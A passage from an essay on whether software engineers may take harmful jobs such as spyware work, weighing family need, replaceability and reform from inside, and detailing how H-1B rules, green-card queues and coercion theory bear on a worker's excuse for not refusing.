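Neither experiment can settle whether the takers acted wrongly. About 18% of participants who were certain that the mice would die anyway still turned down the money, so some evidently thought that taking it would be wrong even if it changed nothing. Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for his part in the company's fraud, seems to have come to a similar view. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

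### Giving the money away, or sending it home

A worker might accept that the job does harm but argue that the salary does more good. 80,000 Hours, which encouraged people to earn money in order to donate it, takes this argument seriously in *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. But it advises against any career that directly causes significant harm, even when the benefits seem larger. Such work may violate people's rights, and it can damage the worker's character and their ability to do good later. People also tend to overestimate the benefits of their plans, and 80,000 Hours recommends special caution when someone stands to gain personally. There is often a harmless job that is almost as good.

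By one rough estimate, many philosophers would allow a serious harm or a violation of someone's rights if the benefits were about 100 times larger. More consequentialist thinkers might accept 10 times, and stricter ones might require over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times might be enough.

The article considers someone in finance who earns $200,000 a year and gives $50,000 of it to charity. It estimates that giving this much to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about seven lives a year, and values this as highly as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans. It gives two estimates of the harm the job does, $42,000 and about $70,000 a year. The benefits are therefore more than 50 times the harm, but even that may not be enough to justify the job. It also matters whether the job uses people as means or exploits them, and whether those it makes worse off have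 consented. Trading against wealthy investors who know the risks passes these tests, but deceiving people about mortgages they can't afford does not. The spyware engineer's job would fail too, because the product is designed to get into phones without their owners' consent.

Few people who say they needed the wage are giving a quarter of it to charity. Many more support relatives, and their case is in some ways stronger. Most people think we owe our parents and children more than strangers. Money sent to a poor country can also do a lot of good. GiveDirectly passes cash to people about 100 times poorer than the average American, and 80,000 Hours counts a dollar given to it as worth at least 20 dollars given to a random American. If a worker's relatives are that poor, the money sent home deserves similar weight, even without the special duty to family.

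A worker who subtracts the harm a replacement would have done must also subtract the income another job would have provided. Suppose an engineer sends home $12,000 a year from a job at a spyware company and could have sent $9,000 from a job at a backup software company. The harmful job adds only $3,000, though that may still matter enormously to the family. The job may well be justified if the extra money pays for a parent's medicine and the engineer only maintains the company's login service. It isn't justified if the money pays for a bigger house and the engineer designs the tool that finds journalists' sources.

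Family duty mainly concerns how people use their own time and money. A son who owes his mother help with the rent may have to work weekends to provide it, but he may not steal it from a neighbour. The people whom a harmful product hurts are like the neighbour, since they never agreed to support the engineer's family. George's case is harder because his children are already suffering, but the weapons might harm other people's children far more.

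Schultz is harsher about "I need this job". He points out that an assassin could say the same, and suspects that people usually say it about the job that pays best. He thinks it highly unlikely that an unethical job is the only one open to most people. He is probably right, especially about experienced programmers in a good job market. But his argument fails for someone who has applied everywhere else and heard nothing, so anyone judging a worker should know whether they had other options before using it.

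### Changing the company from inside

Other workers say they joined to make the company better. Schultz accepts this reason from a few people, mainly managers and senior staff, but thinks anyone else who reflects soberly on what a new employee will actually control will see that it fails. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Michael Cholbi reprints a post by an oil and gas worker in Alberta whose job was to make sure the company followed environmental rules. A colleague claimed to be changing the industry from inside. The worker thought that might be possible one day, but felt unable to make the same argument while being "just a minion who isn't affecting change anywhere".

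Laboratory evidence is slightly more favorable to people who take harmful jobs. In the second experiment by Schneider and colleagues, people hired for harmful work chose to reduce the harm more often than people hired for beneficial work chose to increase the benefit. This surprised the researchers, given who tended to take the harmful jobs. But they had given every worker the power to reduce the harm, which junior engineers seldom have.

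The argument is common among people who consider joining the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on a forum for people interested in effective altruism, advises against joining. It argues that one more researcher is unlikely to substantially improve the odds of a good outcome, even one who resists the company's incentives. It also warns that a researcher who finds something important about safety may be bound by an agreement not to take it elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is more open to the idea. It argues that such a role is the best option for some of its readers, but that some of these roles might be extremely harmful. It advises people to be willing to leave if they come to think their work is harmful.

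That condition is hard to meet for workers who plead economic need or immigration status. Schultz also concludes that someone who took a job to change things must leave once it becomes clear that they can't. Workers who can't afford to leave, or who would lose the right to live in the country, have a weak claim to this justification, because they may have to stay even if their attempt at reform fails. They also risk more by arguing with a manager, and they lack the power of Schindler, who could slow his factories down because he ran them.

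### A smaller fair share

So far the arguments have been about whether some benefit makes up for the harm. Cholbi instead asks how much good people have to do through their jobs. He rejects the view that they must choose whatever job does the most good. His example is Gina, a biochemist with two offers. She could do laboratory research that she would enjoy and that might eventually lead to treatments for unpleasant but not fatal diseases, or she could lobby officials to approve a drug that might prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. If she had to take the lobbying job, she would also have to take the next job like it, and the one after that. Cholbi thinks this is too much to require of her, especially since the company could easily find another lobbyist.

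The fact that someone else would do the job is a better excuse for turning down beneficial work than for doing harmful work. Gina wrongs no one by leaving beneficial work to someone else who will do it. But the victims of harmful work can still complain about whoever did it, even if someone else would have done it otherwise.

Cholbi thinks each person owes only a fair share, the amount they would have to do if everyone did their part. He thinks people who have benefited from just social arrangements probably owe more than people wronged by unjust ones, and people with many professional opportunities owe more than people with few. Someone who can't find a job that does much good can make up their share outside work, by volunteering or giving.

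All of this applies only to jobs that are not wrong in themselves. Cholbi says it is hard to find a precise test for which jobs are wrong in themselves, but he includes work that involves killing or severely injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm. One of his examples is developing ever more lethal agents of microbial warfare, which is roughly what George's laboratory does. Williams defends George's refusal by appeal to George's own convictions, but Cholbi's view would rule out the job even for a chemist who had no convictions about it.

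An applicant who grew up poor, supports two parents and has an offer from a company that makes forgettable mobile games can take it with a clear conscience. A wealthier graduate with six offers might owe the world something better, but this applicant probably doesn't. Poverty makes no difference, however, to whether it is wrong to take a job designing spyware that targets journalists. It reduces how much good the applicant has to do for others, but the journalists have the same right to be left alone whoever builds the tool.

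One could object that this is unfair, because turning down a wrongful job is much harder on a poor applicant than on a rich one, and having a smaller duty to do good doesn't make up for that. This is a fair complaint against the society that left the applicant with so few choices, but it is hard to see how it could be a complaint against the journalists.

Need matters more when a job is borderline. Cholbi's test of "significant harm" is vague enough that people could disagree about how it applies to someone who maintains a login service used by both the spyware and the backup software. A worker with a family to support could reasonably take that job, while a worker with savings should look elsewhere. Schultz thinks employees who learn only after joining that the company is doing wrong, and that they are helping to enable it, must look for work elsewhere. That takes time, so a worker who stays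 for some months while seriously applying for other jobs has done what he asks.

Cholbi does not extend this latitude to an applicant whose only offer is the spyware design job. Taking the job would still be wrong, and someone who took it to keep two parents housed would need an excuse.

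## What refusing would have cost, especially on a work visa

How good that excuse is depends on what the worker and their dependents would have lost if the worker had declined the task or left the job, compared with doing the work.

An engineer can usually avoid a piece of work in more than one way, such as asking for another assignment, quietly looking for a new job and leaving when one turns up, or resigning immediately. The strength of the excuse depends on what the engineer would have lost by taking the least damaging option that was really open. If the spyware company would have moved an engineer to its backup software on request, that engineer can't use the risk of deportation as an excuse.

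How hard it would have been to refuse depends mostly on ordinary facts, such as how long the worker's savings would last. $40,000 lasts sixteen months for someone who spends $2,500 a month, but only five for a family that spends $8,000. Other facts include how many people live on the wage and whether anyone else in the household earns. A signed offer from another company makes refusing much easier, while a friendly message from a recruiter makes very little difference. In the United States, it also matters who pays for health insurance. A federal law known as COBRA lets most dismissed workers keep their employer's plan for up to 18 months, but usually at the full price, which can exceed their rent.

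A worker on a visa also has to establish how long they could stay to look for work and what going home would mean. Zuyi Chen, the engineer in Chicago, would have gone back to Canada alone, which is lonely but safe. Under the same regulation, someone whose country is at war or imprisons people for being gay could face far worse.

Workers can also misjudge what they would lose by refusing. USCIS's *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025), since-archived guidance from the US immigration agency, warned that some laid-off workers wrongly assume they must leave the country within 60 days. Judging a worker's excuse therefore means considering both what the worker actually stood to lose and what they had reason to expect at the time. A worker who sincerely feared the worst but could have learned otherwise from a short call to a lawyer has a weaker excuse than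 one whose fear was accurate.

### Sponsorship and the sixty days

To hire someone on an H-1B visa, an employer petitions the government for a particular worker in a particular job. The programme offers 65,000 visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, and each is approved for three to six years (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Before the changes of 2025, employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 in fees. Workers already counted against the annual limit generally don't have to compete for a place again when they change employers.

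If the job ends early, the worker enters a grace period. Shen (2026) describes the current rule in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that wants to keep it. The worker and their dependents may stay for up to 60 consecutive days, or until their authorised stay ends if that is sooner. They get one grace period for each authorised stay. It doesn't itself authorise work, and the government can shorten or refuse it, though USCIS has rarely done either, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

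People who resign, including those who leave on principle, get the same 60 days as people who are dismissed. According to EIG Law's *USCIS Updates Guidance for Nonimmigrant Workers Following an Employment Termination*, the period starts the day after the job ends, and officials usually treat the last day of paid wages as the end of the job. A company that keeps someone on the payroll for a month's notice therefore gives them an extra month to look for work.

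A new employer has to file its own petition, but the worker may be able to start as soon as it is filed, without waiting for approval. The 60 days are therefore mainly a deadline for filing the petition, which is still tight. If a company takes five weeks to interview and make an offer, and its lawyers take two weeks to prepare the paperwork, that uses 49 days and leaves the worker only 11 to find the vacancy.

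A worker who can't find a sponsor within the 60 days may be able to extend their authorised stay by applying in that time to change to another status, as the immigration law firm BAL explains in *USCIS lists options for laid-off nonimmigrant workers* (2024). But Temple University, relaying the official guidance to its staff, notes that some of the options don't allow the person to work. Changing to visitor status, for example, gives a family more time in the country but no income.

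None of these deadlines applies to someone who looks for a new job while still employed. They can interview for six months and resign on the day the new employer files its petition. Refusing this way often involves the least hardship, though it means staying at the harmful company in the meantime.

On September 11, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. DHS said this would restore a direct link between a worker's status and the job that justified it, according to the abstract reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026) reports that some workers would become deportable as soon as their job ended. The government had posted 31,383 comments by the evening of November 10, when the comment period closed,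 according to IANS's *H-1B grace period plan draws 31,000 comments* (2026). The existing rule stays in force unless DHS issues a final one, so in December 2026 a dismissed worker still has up to 60 days. But a worker deciding this month whether to refuse could reasonably worry about losing that time by spring.

Shen argues that abolition would also slow recovery from a job loss. A dismissed worker would have to apply for visitor status at once, and the government could not decide a new employer's petition until it had approved that application. The Chamber has an interest in describing the damage because its members want to hire these workers. But DHS itself accepts that some workers could lose income and some could end up in deportation proceedings.

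Since July 2024, Australia has given sponsored skilled workers up to 180 days at a time to find a new sponsor, and up to 365 days over the life of the visa. They may work for other employers while they look, which sponsored workers in the United States can't do. An engineer who quits a spyware company in Sydney can therefore keep paying the rent during the search.

### The green card and its queue

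Many H-1B workers who left their job would also lose their employer's sponsorship for permanent residence (a "green card").

The usual route to a green card through an employer has three steps. First, the employer asks the Labor Department to certify that not enough qualified US workers are available for the job and that hiring the foreign worker won't harm the pay and conditions of similar workers. This is called permanent labor certification, or PERM. Then the employer petitions USCIS to classify the worker as an immigrant. Finally, the worker applies for the green card once one is available.

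That last condition can take decades to meet. Congress provides about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for family members, and normally allows no country more than 7% of them. David Bier of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours more immigration, counted 1.8 million cases in the backlog in 2023, about 1.1 million of them from India. An engineer from India can therefore depend on an employer for much longer than a colleague from Brazil.

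How much a worker loses by leaving depends on the step they have reached in the green card process. Before USCIS approves the immigrant petition, leaving generally means starting again with the new employer. After approval, the worker usually keeps their place in the queue, although the new employer must still repeat the first two steps. Approval also lets workers waiting in the queue renew their H-1B past the normal six-year limit. Once the final application has been pending for 180 days, the worker can usually move to a similar job without starting over. So "I would have lost my green card" may be quite misleading from someone eight years into the process, even though it may be true of someone eight months in.

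In October 2026 the government suspended PERM for eight employers: Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL Technologies and Capgemini. Some people mistook this for a freeze on the whole program. The Labor Department will not accept new applications from these companies or process their pending ones, according to KSL's *The skilled foreign tech workers' green card program under attack from Trump*. Meta, Amazon and Google can still take part, and the freeze doesn't appear to affect current H-1B holders directly. Pereira's *US green card freeze* describes the suspension as indefinite.

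The suspension means that workers at those eight firms who are still at the first step have less to lose by leaving. An engineer whose application is frozen at Microsoft gives up very little by moving to a company that can still file one, but such a company is hard to find. In November the Labor Department also proposed to rebuild the PERM labour-market test and to bar certification after a layoff. The proposal could reduce the number of employers able to sponsor anyone, but it has no legal effect yet, and comments are open until January 19, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Labor Department Proposes to Rebuild the PERM Labor Market Test* (2026).

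### The $100,000 fee

President Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions would not, in most cases, stop another company from hiring a worker who refuses to build harmful technology. The National Law Review explains that the September 2025 proclamation covered certain new petitions for people whose visas would be approved through consulates abroad. It doesn't cover a worker who is already in the country and changes employers.

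The fee is also blocked for now. A federal judge struck it down on June 8, 2026 as a tax that Congress never authorised, and on July 24 an appeals court refused to put that ruling on hold. A second judge has since ruled against the fee too (Ramesh, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026). But the courts set aside only the policy that applied the proclamation and left the proclamation itself in place, according to the immigration firm Klasko Law. In September Trump extended the proclamation to September 21, 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026).

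In *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), DHS has proposed a separate charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the annual limit. The charge would not apply to a change of employer (Barnes & Thornburg, *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision*, 2026).

The fees do affect how final a departure would be. A worker who runs out of time, goes home and later finds a willing American employer might need the kind of petition that the proclamation covers. If the government wins its appeal, few companies will pay $100,000 to bring back an ordinary engineer. A new graduate looking for a first H-1B has more to fear from the proposed charge than an experienced worker who already has an H-1B.

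### How much the visa holds people in place

Skilled workers on temporary visas do change jobs, though probably less often than they would with complete freedom. In *How Restricted Is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?*, Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie (2019) used a large US survey of college graduates and found that workers on temporary visas changed employers voluntarily about as often as similar workers born in the United States. But their moves jumped when they received permanent residence, which suggests that some had been waiting for it. From the size of that jump, they estimated that the visa had reduced mobility by about 20%. If ten in a hundred workers would have changed jobs in a year with complete freedom, about eight did so on the visa.

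*Inter-firm Mobility and Return Migration Patterns of Skilled Guest Workers*, by Briggs Depew, Peter Norlander and Todd Sørensen (2017), also found considerable movement between employers among staff of six large Indian IT companies in the United States. Bier counted about 24,000 job changes by H-1B workers in 2005 and more than 130,000 in 2022, though part of that rise must come from growth in the number of H-1B workers.

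The restriction still costs workers money. In *The Value of an Employment-Based Green Card*, Sankar Mukhopadhyay and David Oxborrow (2012) estimated that getting a green card raised a sponsored worker's pay by about $11,860 a year. Some of that gain presumably comes from being able to leave for a better offer, or to threaten to leave.

These averages mostly cover people who chose when to move and had time to line up a sponsor first, unlike a worker who has 60 days to find one after losing a job in a dispute with a manager. Hunt and Xie's data also predate the 60-day grace period, so the people they counted could not rely on it if a move went wrong. The studies are good evidence against assuming that any given H-1B worker had no way out, but weak evidence about the options of a worker who had to decide within days.

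### Theranos and Twitter

A work visa can give an employer power over an employee even if the employer never mentions it. Theranos, a Silicon Valley company that claimed to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, gave patients unreliable results for years. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed it, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that the company employed dozens of Indians, most of them on H-1B visas. Their boss, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, was known for firing people suddenly and for checking when they came and went. Carreyrou says that these employees stood to lose their right to stay in the country as well as their wages if they were fired, and he compares their position to indentured servitude.

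Hunt and Xie's 20% makes that comparison sound exaggerated, and it comes from data gathered under the same rules. But their figure describes people who mostly chose when to leave, whereas Balwani's staff could lose their jobs without warning. The 60-day grace period took effect only in January 2017, after the main events at Theranos. Before that, the government expected workers to leave the country once the sponsored job ended, a policy DHS now proposes to restore. Balwani's staff therefore had even less protection than Chen did.

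Carreyrou's book also shows that workers can face serious consequences even when they don't depend on a visa. Tyler Shultz, a young American who reported Theranos's practices, had no immigration status to lose, but the company's lawyers pursued him, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence. Declining to do the work would have hurt him much less than exposing it did. Anyone judging what an H-1B engineer at Theranos risked by quietly leaving should consider that separately from what anyone there risked by speaking out.

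In November 2022, soon after taking over Twitter and laying off about half its staff, Elon Musk gave the remaining employees until the following afternoon to commit to long, "extremely hardcore" work or leave with three months' severance pay. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, estimated that Twitter had between 625 and 670 workers on H-1B visas, about 8% of its staff before the layoffs.

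Twitter offered everyone the same three months' severance, which would have given a citizen three months' money to look for work. Severance generally doesn't postpone the end of the job for someone on an H-1B, so the 60 days they had to find a new sponsor would have run out before the money did. Meta had also announced 11,000 layoffs the week before, and some of those people were looking for sponsors too. An H-1B worker might have left Twitter easily with a year to plan, but had about a day and a half to decide whether to start the search in a falling market.

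We can't tell from either case what a particular person would have lost. An H-1B holder at Twitter with a standing offer from another company could have left and lost almost nothing, and the strangers who blamed those who stayed couldn't know who had such an offer.

### One engineer and two dependents

One example is the H-1B engineer at the spyware company who writes the code that copies messages. Her manager wants her to extend it to another messaging app, and she is thinking of refusing. Her husband isn't allowed to work, and they have a four-year-old. All the figures here are invented, and anyone judging a real case would use real ones.

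She takes home $9,000 a month and the family spends $6,500. They have $30,000 in savings. If she were dismissed, keeping the employer's health plan would cost $2,200 a month. Her green-card application is still at the first step, and she has no other offer.

She puts the chance that the company will dismiss her at 60%, judging by how it has treated others who refused. Otherwise it will move her to another team at the same pay. If it dismisses her, she thinks there is an even chance that a new employer will file a petition in time and start her on day 60 at the same salary. If nobody does, the family goes home. The move costs $10,000. She finds work there after four months, earning $2,500 a month after tax, and the family lives on $1,500 a month.

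If she finds a new sponsor, she loses two months' pay and pays for two months of health cover:

2 × ($9,000 + $2,200) = $22,400

If the family has to leave, refusing costs them $57,400 over the year. Had she kept the job, they would have saved $2,500 a month, or $30,000. Instead they spend $17,400 during the two months of searching, $10,000 on the move and $15,000 on ten months at home, while she earns $15,000 in the last six months. That leaves them $27,400 poorer than they were at the start of the year.

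Each of these outcomes has a 30% chance, so the expected loss in the first year is:

0.3 × $22,400 + 0.3 × $57,400 = $23,940

That number leaves out most of what she fears. She faces a 30% chance that the whole family will have to leave the country where they have made their life. If they did, they would arrive with $2,600, enough to live on for less than two months, and her first wage would be four months away. They may or may not have relatives who could take them in. Even after she found work, they would save $1,500 a month less than before, and she would have lost her progress toward a green card.

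If we count only lost pay, refusing carried a 60% chance of losing two months' wages, or $18,000. The expected loss is then $10,800, which is less than half the full cost and leaves out the move. People make this mistake when they look at an engineer's salary and conclude that she could afford to refuse.

Even on these rather gloomy assumptions, she has a 70% chance of remaining in the United States and a 40% chance of losing nothing. She could improve those odds by looking for another job before she refused. Concluding that she had no choice just because she holds an H-1B would therefore be the opposite mistake. Changing one fact at a time shows that the answer depends much more on her circumstances than on which visa she holds.

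Suppose another company is ready to sponsor her, with a firm offer at the same salary and a petition prepared. She resigns and starts there two weeks later. She loses $4,500 in pay and perhaps a month's health premium, for a total of at most $6,700. She has to restart her green-card application and runs a small risk that the government will reject the petition, but her family can almost certainly stay in the country.

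Once her green card is granted, she can stay in the country as long as she likes. Suppose that if she is dismissed, she still has an even chance of finding work in two months and otherwise needs five. The longer search costs 5 × $11,200 = $56,000, so her expected loss is $23,520, almost the same as on the visa. But the chance of having to leave the country falls from 30% to zero. How long she can search now depends on her savings, which would run out about three and a half months into a five-month search. This estimate is on the high side, because her husband could probably work too if he also had a green card, and she might receive unemployment benefit.

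**Six more months of savings**, at $8,700 a month including health cover, would add $52,200. This wouldn't give her more time to find a sponsor, and her expected loss and her chance of having to leave would stay the same. But if they had to leave, the family would arrive home with $54,800 and no fear of running out of money before her first wage.

| | Expected loss in the first year | Chance of having to leave | Savings at their lowest |
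|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B, no other offer | $23,940 | 30% | Run out before her first wage at home |
| Second sponsor ready | Up to $6,700 | Close to zero | About $24,500 |
| Green card | $23,520 | Zero | Run out during a five-month search |
| H-1B, six more months of savings | $23,940 | 30% | $48,800 |

If DHS abolishes the grace period, the outcomes in the first and last rows get much worse. Without a job offer, she could no longer count on two months to find one. She has a 60% chance of being dismissed, and in most of those cases she would have to leave or stay on as a visitor without pay.

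All these figures except those for the second sponsor depend on the chance of dismissal, which is also the number a frightened person is most likely to get wrong. If it were 20% instead of 60%, her expected loss on the visa would fall to $7,980 and her chance of having to leave to 10%. Finding out what happened to the last engineer who refused would help test her estimate.

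## Whether the motive was need or advancement

Refusing would have cost the H-1B engineer about $24,000 on average. A graduate overseas who turns down a job at the same spyware company might also give up $24,000 in earnings. Many people would still sympathise more with the engineer, because her family could lose the life it already has, while the graduate would only miss a better one. Philosophers usually approach this difference by distinguishing threats from offers.

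### Threats and offers

"Your money or your life" is a threat, and "work for me and I will pay you" is an offer. Philosophers still start from Robert Nozick's 1969 account of the difference, which compares each proposal with a baseline, the situation the person would otherwise have been in. A threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline if they refused, while an offer would leave them better off if they accepted. According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, Nozick used two baselines, what would normally happen and what morally ought to happen.

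The two baselines usually give the same answer, but they differ in Nozick's example of a man who beats his slave every morning. One day the man says he will skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and since the slave would rather not be beaten, the proposal is a threat.

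In *Coercive Wage Offers*, David Zimmerman (1981) discusses another of Nozick's cases. A dealer tells an addict that he will keep selling the usual $20 dose only if the addict also does something unpleasant. The dealer ought not to sell the drug at all, but the addict prefers the normal arrangement, so this too is a threat.

If the graduate refuses the job abroad, she stays where she was, so by the normal baseline the company has made her an offer. The engineer already works at the company, and her manager tells her to extend the spyware or leave. She would normally have kept her job, so he is threatening her.

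Whether he also threatens her under the moral baseline depends on what an employer may demand. Kiener reports that some philosophers see coercion in "Sleep with me or I will fire you" but not in "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you". Copying journalists' messages is hard to count as a legitimate duty. The engineer has a stronger complaint if the company hired her to work on its backup software and then moved her to spyware than if she knowingly took the spyware job.

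Not every threat puts much pressure on a person. Zimmerman says that P coerces Q into doing A, by threatening T, only if

u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

Here u is how good an outcome is for Q, and n is a threshold. So Q must be a good deal better off giving in than holding out. The mugger's victim easily passes this test, but someone who hands over money to stop a stranger from tying their shoelaces together does not. Zimmerman is unsure about a man who pays $199 to save his $200 white blazer from a splash of ink, and he doubts that anyone can fix n precisely.

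The distinction between threats and offers therefore doesn't quite match the distinction between need and advancement. A manager can threaten to withhold a bonus that a rich engineer was counting on, and a stranger can offer a job to someone who hasn't eaten for two days.

### Two factories on an island

Philosophers disagree about whether an offer to a desperate person can coerce them. Zimmerman thinks it sometimes can. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island beach, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job in the factory. The man will starve if he refuses. In a second version, the island's only other factory owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, sees the man first and makes the same offer. Zimmerman argues that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper kept him from the better jobs on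 the mainland.

On this account, an offer is coercive if the person would strongly prefer a different starting point that is really possible, and whoever makes the offer actively prevents them from having it. Scott Anderson's encyclopedia entry, also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, reports Lawrence Alexander's objection that this would make every wage offer coercive, because factory owners could give their factories to the workers, who would like that, but the owners prevent it. One could answer that keeping one's own property is not the relevant kind of prevention, but that depends on who is entitled to the factory, and Zimmerman wanted an account of coercion that didn't depend on such moral questions.

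Alan Wertheimer builds those moral questions into his theory. As Kiener explains it, a proposal coerces someone only if it is wrongful and the person is morally entitled to give in to it. If someone threatens to trample your flowers unless you kill a stranger, you are not entitled to give in, but you may be entitled to damage a car to save your arm. Wertheimer also thinks that desperate people need to be able to make binding agreements. A man with cancer wants his consent to chemotherapy to count, and a man close to starvation wants the same for his consent to an unattractive job. So for Wertheimer, desperation alone does not make the second factory owner's offer coercive.

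Two cases in one of Zimmerman's footnotes illustrate the disagreement. In the first, P steals a car that Q needs to earn a living, then offers to return it if Q does a disagreeable task. In the second, Q had stolen the car from P years earlier, and P takes it back before making the same offer. In both cases P removes Q from a situation that Q strongly preferred, but P had a right to do so in the second. Anyone who thinks that P coerces Q only in the first case is treating coercion as a moral matter, as Wertheimer does. Zimmerman says he is unsure about the second case.

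Most companies that employ people on H-1B visas resemble the second factory owner, because they didn't write the 60-day rule, though they may profit from it. A company comes closer to the kidnapper if it promises to file a green-card application and then delays it to keep the worker from leaving. Intention matters to Zimmerman. He thinks a prosecutor who brings a serious charge just to frighten a defendant into a plea bargain makes a coercive offer, but one who believes in the charge and only later thinks of a bargain does not.

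Anderson's entry adds an argument from G. A. Cohen that applies well to visa holders. Each worker in a group may be free to leave as long as the others don't all try to. If 600 visa holders quit in the same week, there may not be sponsors for all of them, so as a group they are not free to leave. But a visa holder who had a sponsor waiting can't use the group's lack of freedom as an excuse.

### Duress in contracts

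Contract law has a doctrine of economic duress, which lets someone escape an agreement made under improper financial pressure. Kiener and Patterson (2026) argue in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* that the doctrine is about the party applying the pressure. US courts generally ask whether that party made a threat or did something similar, whether this was wrongful, and whether the other party had any reasonable alternative to giving in. Desperate circumstances, such as a worker's financial need, are not enough. In one case, people had sold a painting to secure their safety, and the court let the sale stand because the other side had not caused the danger.

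Kiener and Patterson borrow two examples from Tom Dougherty. In the first, a man called Uncool tells the owner of a struggling club that he will stop coming, which would cost it $1,000 in profit, unless he is let into the VIP area. In the second, he threatens instead to spread false rumours that would cost the club the same amount. The owner feels the same pressure in both cases, but his consent is valid only in the first, because Uncool is free to stay at home but not to slander anyone. They conclude that duress disqualifies the person who applied it from claiming rights under the agreement.

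They apply this to employers. A company may make legitimate demands about the job and dismiss people for legitimate business reasons. It disqualifies itself if it uses the threat of dismissal to extract something unrelated, such as a lower wage for the same work or a promise not to join a competitor. On their account, if the spyware company threatened to fire an engineer unless she gave up her right to sue it, she might be able to cancel that agreement. But the doctrine covers only what she and the company owe each other, and the journalists are not parties to the contract.

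Kiener and Patterson also use Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure and coercive burden. Pressure is the hardship of refusing minus the hardship of complying, and burden is the two added together. Suppose that refusing would cause each of two engineers 50 units of hardship. One is horrified by the spyware, so complying causes her 30 units. The other doesn't care who gets hurt, so complying causes him none. Her pressure is 20 and her burden is 80, while his pressure and burden are both 50. It would be absurd to excuse him more readily because he doesn't care about the harm. A worker's feeling of having had no choice can therefore come partly from not minding the work.

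### Exploited and still answerable

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, even if they gain from the deal. As *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* points out, economists can show that sweatshop workers are financially better off with their jobs, but not that this is all that matters morally. An employer who underpays an engineer because she can't easily leave wrongs her, even though she may earn far more than she would at home.

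That wrong gives her a claim against her employer, but it doesn't reduce what she owes the people her code harms. Suppose the second factory on the island makes land mines. The worker from the beach can fairly complain about his wages, but his low pay doesn't weaken the complaint that a child who steps on one of the mines has against him. If anything excuses him, it is that he would otherwise have starved, and he would have the same excuse if the factory had paid him well.

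Coercion doesn't always excuse a person either. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break a man's window unless he kills another person. The threat wrongs the man, but he is no less to blame if he kills. Some theorists therefore use separate tests for whether coercion wrongs a person, invalidates their consent, or reduces their blame. Zimmerman suggests a simpler description, that such a person "is coerced but he has a prior obligation to resist".

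Tech workers on visas can be exploited and also build something terrible. Many debates about them go wrong because one side makes the first point, the other makes the second, and each treats its own point as an answer to the other's.

### The case for counting upward mobility

The report has so far treated a worker who wants a better life more strictly than one who wants to keep what they have. That may be unfair to people who start with very little.

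"Advancement" is a misleading word for a raise that takes a family from $20,000 a year to $40,000. Economists often assume that each doubling of income does a household about the same amount of good. On that assumption, the raise is worth as much to this family as going from $200,000 to $400,000 is to a richer one. It is worth about seven times as much as a $20,000 raise would be to the richer family. The money may also pay for a sister's schooling, or mean that one illness no longer ruins the whole family.

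The graduate can also argue from Nozick's moral baseline. If she grew up poor because of an unjust society, she is already worse off than she should have been. Turning down the job leaves her below that baseline, much as the slave is below his on an ordinary morning. Taking it would only bring her closer to what she was owed. A rich engineer who wants a second house can't make this argument. The people who tell her to wait for a less harmful job may well have inherited the security she is trying to earn.

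A famous employer can also matter more to someone without connections. One student surveyed by Abdalla and colleagues said a big company's name and the opportunities it brings are hard to pass up, "especially early on in my career". Someone whose parents know people in the industry may get another chance like that after turning one down.

The journalists harmed by the spyware can reasonably reply that the graduate may be owed a better life, but they don't owe it to her. They didn't make her poor, and some of them may be poorer than she will be after her first month's pay. They have a moral baseline too, and the spyware pushes them below it.

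People born into poverty can also keep citing it as an excuse after it has become a weak one. It is a good argument for taking a first secure income but a poor one for seeking a third promotion, when the person may feel just as far behind because they now compare themselves with richer colleagues. While a worker is still insecure and has no harmless way out of poverty, it seems reasonable to give their wish to escape it some weight, and much more than a rich person's wish for a raise. That is a reason to judge the worker less harshly, but it doesn't make the work permissible.

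*Who Speaks for Ethics?*, the survey of 217 software practitioners, found that women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others, and that marginalised practitioners felt more able to act on them. This is a reason not to assume that disadvantaged workers care less about ethics. It is only modest evidence about people climbing out of poverty, because the participants came from a paid online panel and people in marginalised groups are not necessarily poor.

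### What workers say about their reasons

Surveys show that software workers have both motives, but they are poor at separating one from the other.

Abdalla and colleagues asked 129 computer science students and recent graduates to rank what mattered to them in a job. Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, followed by professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38), location (3.47) and workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last of the six named factors, at 5.01. But the ranking doesn't show whether students wanted the money out of need, since a student who can't pay rent and one who wants a sports car would both put pay first.

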